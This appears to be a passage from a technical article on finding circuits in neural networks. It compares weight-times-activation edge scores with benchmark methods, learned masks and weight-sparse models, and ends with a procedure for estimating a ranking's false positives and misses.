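These tests all come from the laboratory that developed the graphs, and other researchers' tests often use different tasks and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to make methods comparable. The benchmark covers four tasks and five models, and one of its two tracks tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter most for a task. The competition that Nikankin and colleagues entered used this track.

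For edges, a method supplies a ranking, and the benchmark builds circuits of different sizes from it. Each circuit keeps its own signals, while replacement values go to every other edge. Its faithfulness is

f = (M_circuit − M_empty) / (M_model − M_empty)

where M is the metric, and "empty" means that every edge carries a replacement value. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. The benchmark then combines the results for all sizes in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

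CPR and CMD can favour different edges. In the earlier example, eight edges each raised a metric by 2 and two edges each lowered it by 3, giving the full model a score of 10. A circuit with only the eight raising edges would score 16, or a faithfulness of 1.6. This raises the circuit's CPR, but it also increases its CMD, because its faithfulness at that size is 0.6 away from the full model's value of 1. CPR is useful for finding edges that promote the answer, while CMD is a better test of whether a circuit behaves like the full model.

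*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) compares its own method with six others on the benchmark:

| Method | How it scores an edge |
|---|---|
| Edge activation patching | Patches each edge exactly |
| EAP | Estimates the patching effect from one gradient |
| EAP-IG | Averages the gradient over several blended inputs |
| Hybrid ensemble | Combines the scores of other methods |
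| Information flow routes | Measures how much each contribution adds to the vector it joins |
| Uniform gradient sampling | Learns which edges to keep |

None of these methods uses the plain weight-times-activation score. Information flow routes come closest, because they score contributions from a normal forward pass without a gradient or a corrupted prompt. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and learned masks did best. This suggests that scoring contributions alone is less effective, but we can't infer from it how the exact product of weight and activation would have performed.

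Later entries also use more than the forward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, which replaces gradients with relevance coefficients, on Llama 3.1. RelP worked well as judged by CMD, both for edges between large components and for finer units. In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that their trained ranking of edges came first on the official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, with an average score of 5.6. If this is a CPR, the circuits scored far above the full model on average, so the result is stronger evidence that the method finds edges that promote the answer than that its circuits imitate the model.

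The trained method also has an advantage over a fixed formula, because it is trained to optimise almost the same thing that the benchmark measures. The secret test set prevents the method from memorising the test prompts, but it can't show that the original model uses the selected edges in the same way.

### Learned masks

Several of the strongest methods learn a mask, which is a set of switches that determine what each edge or component transmits. For an edge with a mask value m between 0 and 1,

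signal = m × original signal + (1 − m) × replacement

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) applies masks to the signals each component takes from the residual stream. Training starts with the whole network and adjusts the masks by gradient descent to keep performance high and the circuit small. The method then rounds the masks to 0 or 1, and the edges left at 1 form the circuit.

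A learned mask can account for interactions that single-edge scores miss. If two edges are redundant, ablating either one alone has no effect, but training the mask will keep at least one if the task needs it. Which one it keeps may be arbitrary. Masks also need a training run for each task, whereas one forward pass gives every weight-times-activation score.

Gao and colleagues learned masks for nodes instead of edges. They gave each node a number τ, leaving the node on if τ was positive and otherwise fixing its activation at its average over the training data. This switch has no useful gradient because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so they kept the sharp switch in the forward pass but used the slope of a smooth curve in the backward pass. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 or less.

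### Networks with very few weights

The method worked best on the models that Gao and colleagues trained to have very few nonzero weights. They compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted text equally well. Across 20 simple Python tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Each neuron in the sparse model has only a few connections, so a person can often interpret an individual weight in its circuits.

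The circuit for closing strings, which uses nine of its central components' 41 edges, is the simplest of the three that the researchers studied by hand. The other two were harder to isolate:

| Task | Central neurons or channels | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 |
| Counting nested brackets | 6 | 283 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 |

The bracket figures leave out 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the string circuit without examples of the task, but think this would be difficult for the other two. Activations might help narrow the list of edges. Only about a quarter of the activations in these models are nonzero, so many unused edges would score zero on any one prompt. The researchers didn't test how well ranking edges by score would recover their circuits.

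The bracket circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the preceding text, and decides that a list is nested if the average is high enough. This mechanism predicts two mistakes. An extra unmatched bracket in a comment should make a flat list look nested, and a very long nested list should look flat because its length dilutes the signal. The complete model made both mistakes. This is stronger evidence than the circuit's performance on the original task, because the predictions concerned new inputs and a network with nothing removed.

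Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, so this approach can't simply replace edge scores in large models.

### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Drori replicated the main results but found that pruned circuits can be unfaithful, meaning that they don't reflect how the original model does the task. He reports that components can serve different functions in the circuit than in the full model. A circuit can also behave very differently from the model on inputs only slightly unlike those used for pruning.

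An invented example shows how pruning can create a mechanism. Suppose a neuron computes T = ReLU(a − b). Signal a is 1 for a double quotation mark and 0 for a single one, and b is always 1 on this task, so T is always 0. But if b is usually inactive elsewhere, its average over the training data might be only 0.2. The table shows the effect of pruning b.

| Quotation mark | T in the full model | T after replacing b with its average |
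|---|---|---|
| Double | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(1 − 0.2) = 0.8 |
| Single | ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(0 − 0.2) = 0 |

T's activation now differs between the two marks, and the pruned circuit can use that difference to produce the right answer. The circuit scores well on the training objective because it is small and accurate. But in the full model, T never carries this information. Every edge leaving T has a weight-times-activation score of zero on these prompts, so the simpler method correctly excludes a mechanism that the mask would include.

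Gao and colleagues tested necessity by removing only the circuit's nodes. This test would expose a circuit that depended entirely on T, but could miss one that combined T with parts the model really uses. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method, replaces each activation with values from other inputs that are equivalent under the explanation, and checks whether the behaviour persists.

Drori recommends that researchers not judge methods only by how small and accurate their circuits are, and the same advice applies to edge rankings. If a model still performs the task when we keep only the top-ranked edges, those edges are sufficient under our ablation, but the pruned model may perform the task in a different way from the original.

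### How stable are the top-ranked weights?

A ranking should also stay similar when we repeat the analysis. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested this on transformers with about 416 million parameters. The models predicted steps in simple logical proofs written for Lean, a program that checks mathematics. On nine tasks, they compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero.

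One study scored each weight by multiplying it by the difference in the source's activation between two prompts and by an average gradient at the target. The weight-times-activation score includes neither the difference nor the gradient. On every task, the ten highest-ranked weights in the dense model and the ten highest in the sparse model shared no weights.

The lack of overlap is weaker evidence of instability than it sounds, because there are so many weights that random selections of ten also had no overlap in simulations. The two models were also trained separately, and networks can do the same calculation with differently numbered neurons, so the weights may not match exactly even if the mechanism is the same.

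The researchers also compared attention heads in the dense and sparse models. For each model, they counted the connections that passed through each head in a circuit and selected the ten heads with the highest counts. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.666, equivalent to about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had the same count, and ties had been broken by the heads' order in the model. When ties were broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, so most of the apparent agreement came from how the heads were numbered.

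Results from the same model were more stable. When Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction with a different random seed, the top ten groups of connections had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80. For the sparse model, random choices from the same candidates gave 0.75 to 0.77, so this overlap is weak evidence of stability. The order of the whole list is stronger evidence, because its agreement was 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.4 for shuffled lists.

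### Top-ranked weights under ablation

Two rankings can agree and both be wrong, so Sheng and Fu also compared them with the results of interventions. For each task, they checked how many of the ten heads chosen by connection counts were among the 100 heads, out of 1,024, whose removal changed the loss most. Of the 90 selections across all tasks, 31 were in this group in the dense model and 46 in the sparse model, while random selection would give about nine. Connection counts therefore predict causal importance better than chance, but about two-thirds of the selected heads in the dense model and half in the sparse model were outside the top 100.

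One experiment tested the weight scores by setting the 10,000 highest-ranked weights, about 0.002% of the model, to zero. The control zeroed the same number of random nonzero weights from the same matrices. The table gives the increase in loss per token on four of the nine tasks.

| Task | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Prove "p and q" | 0.0002 | 1.22 |
| Prove "(p and q) or r" | 1.21 | 0.31 |
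| An "or" statement inside an "and" | 0.007 | 0.11 |
| "And", "or" and "and" combined | −0.03 | −0.0008 |

Removing the top weights raised the loss more than removing random ones in 16 of the 18 cases. Many of these differences are large, since the random removals never changed the loss by more than 0.0006 on average. However, the top-ranked weights can matter more than random ones and still matter little. On three tasks in the dense model, removing the top weights raised the loss by less than 0.001, possibly because other weights could do the same work.

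In the two remaining cases, both for the most complicated task, the loss fell. Sheng and Fu point out that ranking by absolute value can select edges with opposing effects. Removing the edges that oppose the right answer can then lower the loss by more than removing the others raises it. Even when the score includes a gradient, the highest-ranked edges may not all support the behaviour.

### A way to check a ranking

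None of these studies gives an error rate that we can apply to a new model or task. Anyone who uses the weight-times-activation score to find a circuit can estimate the error directly:

1. **Fix the test.** Choose the prompts, the metric, the replacement values and the smallest effect that counts as important before looking at the ranking. Let attention patterns change when patching, unless the claim is only about direct edges.
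2. **Rank the edges.** Record how the ranking treats signs, different targets and ties.
3. **Patch the top edges one at a time.** Count those with effects below the threshold. These are false positives.
4. **Patch a random sample of the other edges.** Count those with effects above the threshold. These are misses. The sample should include edges with a score of zero, because a source that is silent in the clean run may be active in the corrupted one.
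5. **Ablate edges jointly.** Remove all the top edges together, then restore them and remove all the others. Repeat both tests with random sets of the same size from the same layers. If the low-ranked edges have little effect separately but a large effect together, the ranking has probably missed redundant or backup routes.
6. **Try new prompts.** Include some that differ slightly from those used for the ranking, and check that the circuit and the full model still make the same mistakes.

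False positives and missed edges both matter, and a ranking can miss most of the important edges even when few low-scoring edges are important. Suppose we rank the 32,000 edges in the graph of GPT-2 small by score and patch the top 300. If 240 have an important effect, the other 60, or 20%, are false positives. We then patch a sample of 600 from the remaining 31,700 edges and find that six, or 1%, are important. At that rate, the ranking missed about 317 important edges in the whole graph, so the top 300 contain only 240 of roughly 557 important edges, or 43%.

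Testing the top 300 edges and 600 sampled from the rest, one at a time, on 100 pairs of prompts takes 90,000 patched passes, compared with 3.2 million for testing every edge. However, the sample gives only a rough estimate of how many important edges fall outside the top 300. Even if none of the 600 sampled edges were important, the true rate could be as high as about 0.5% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean up to 160 important edges were missed.
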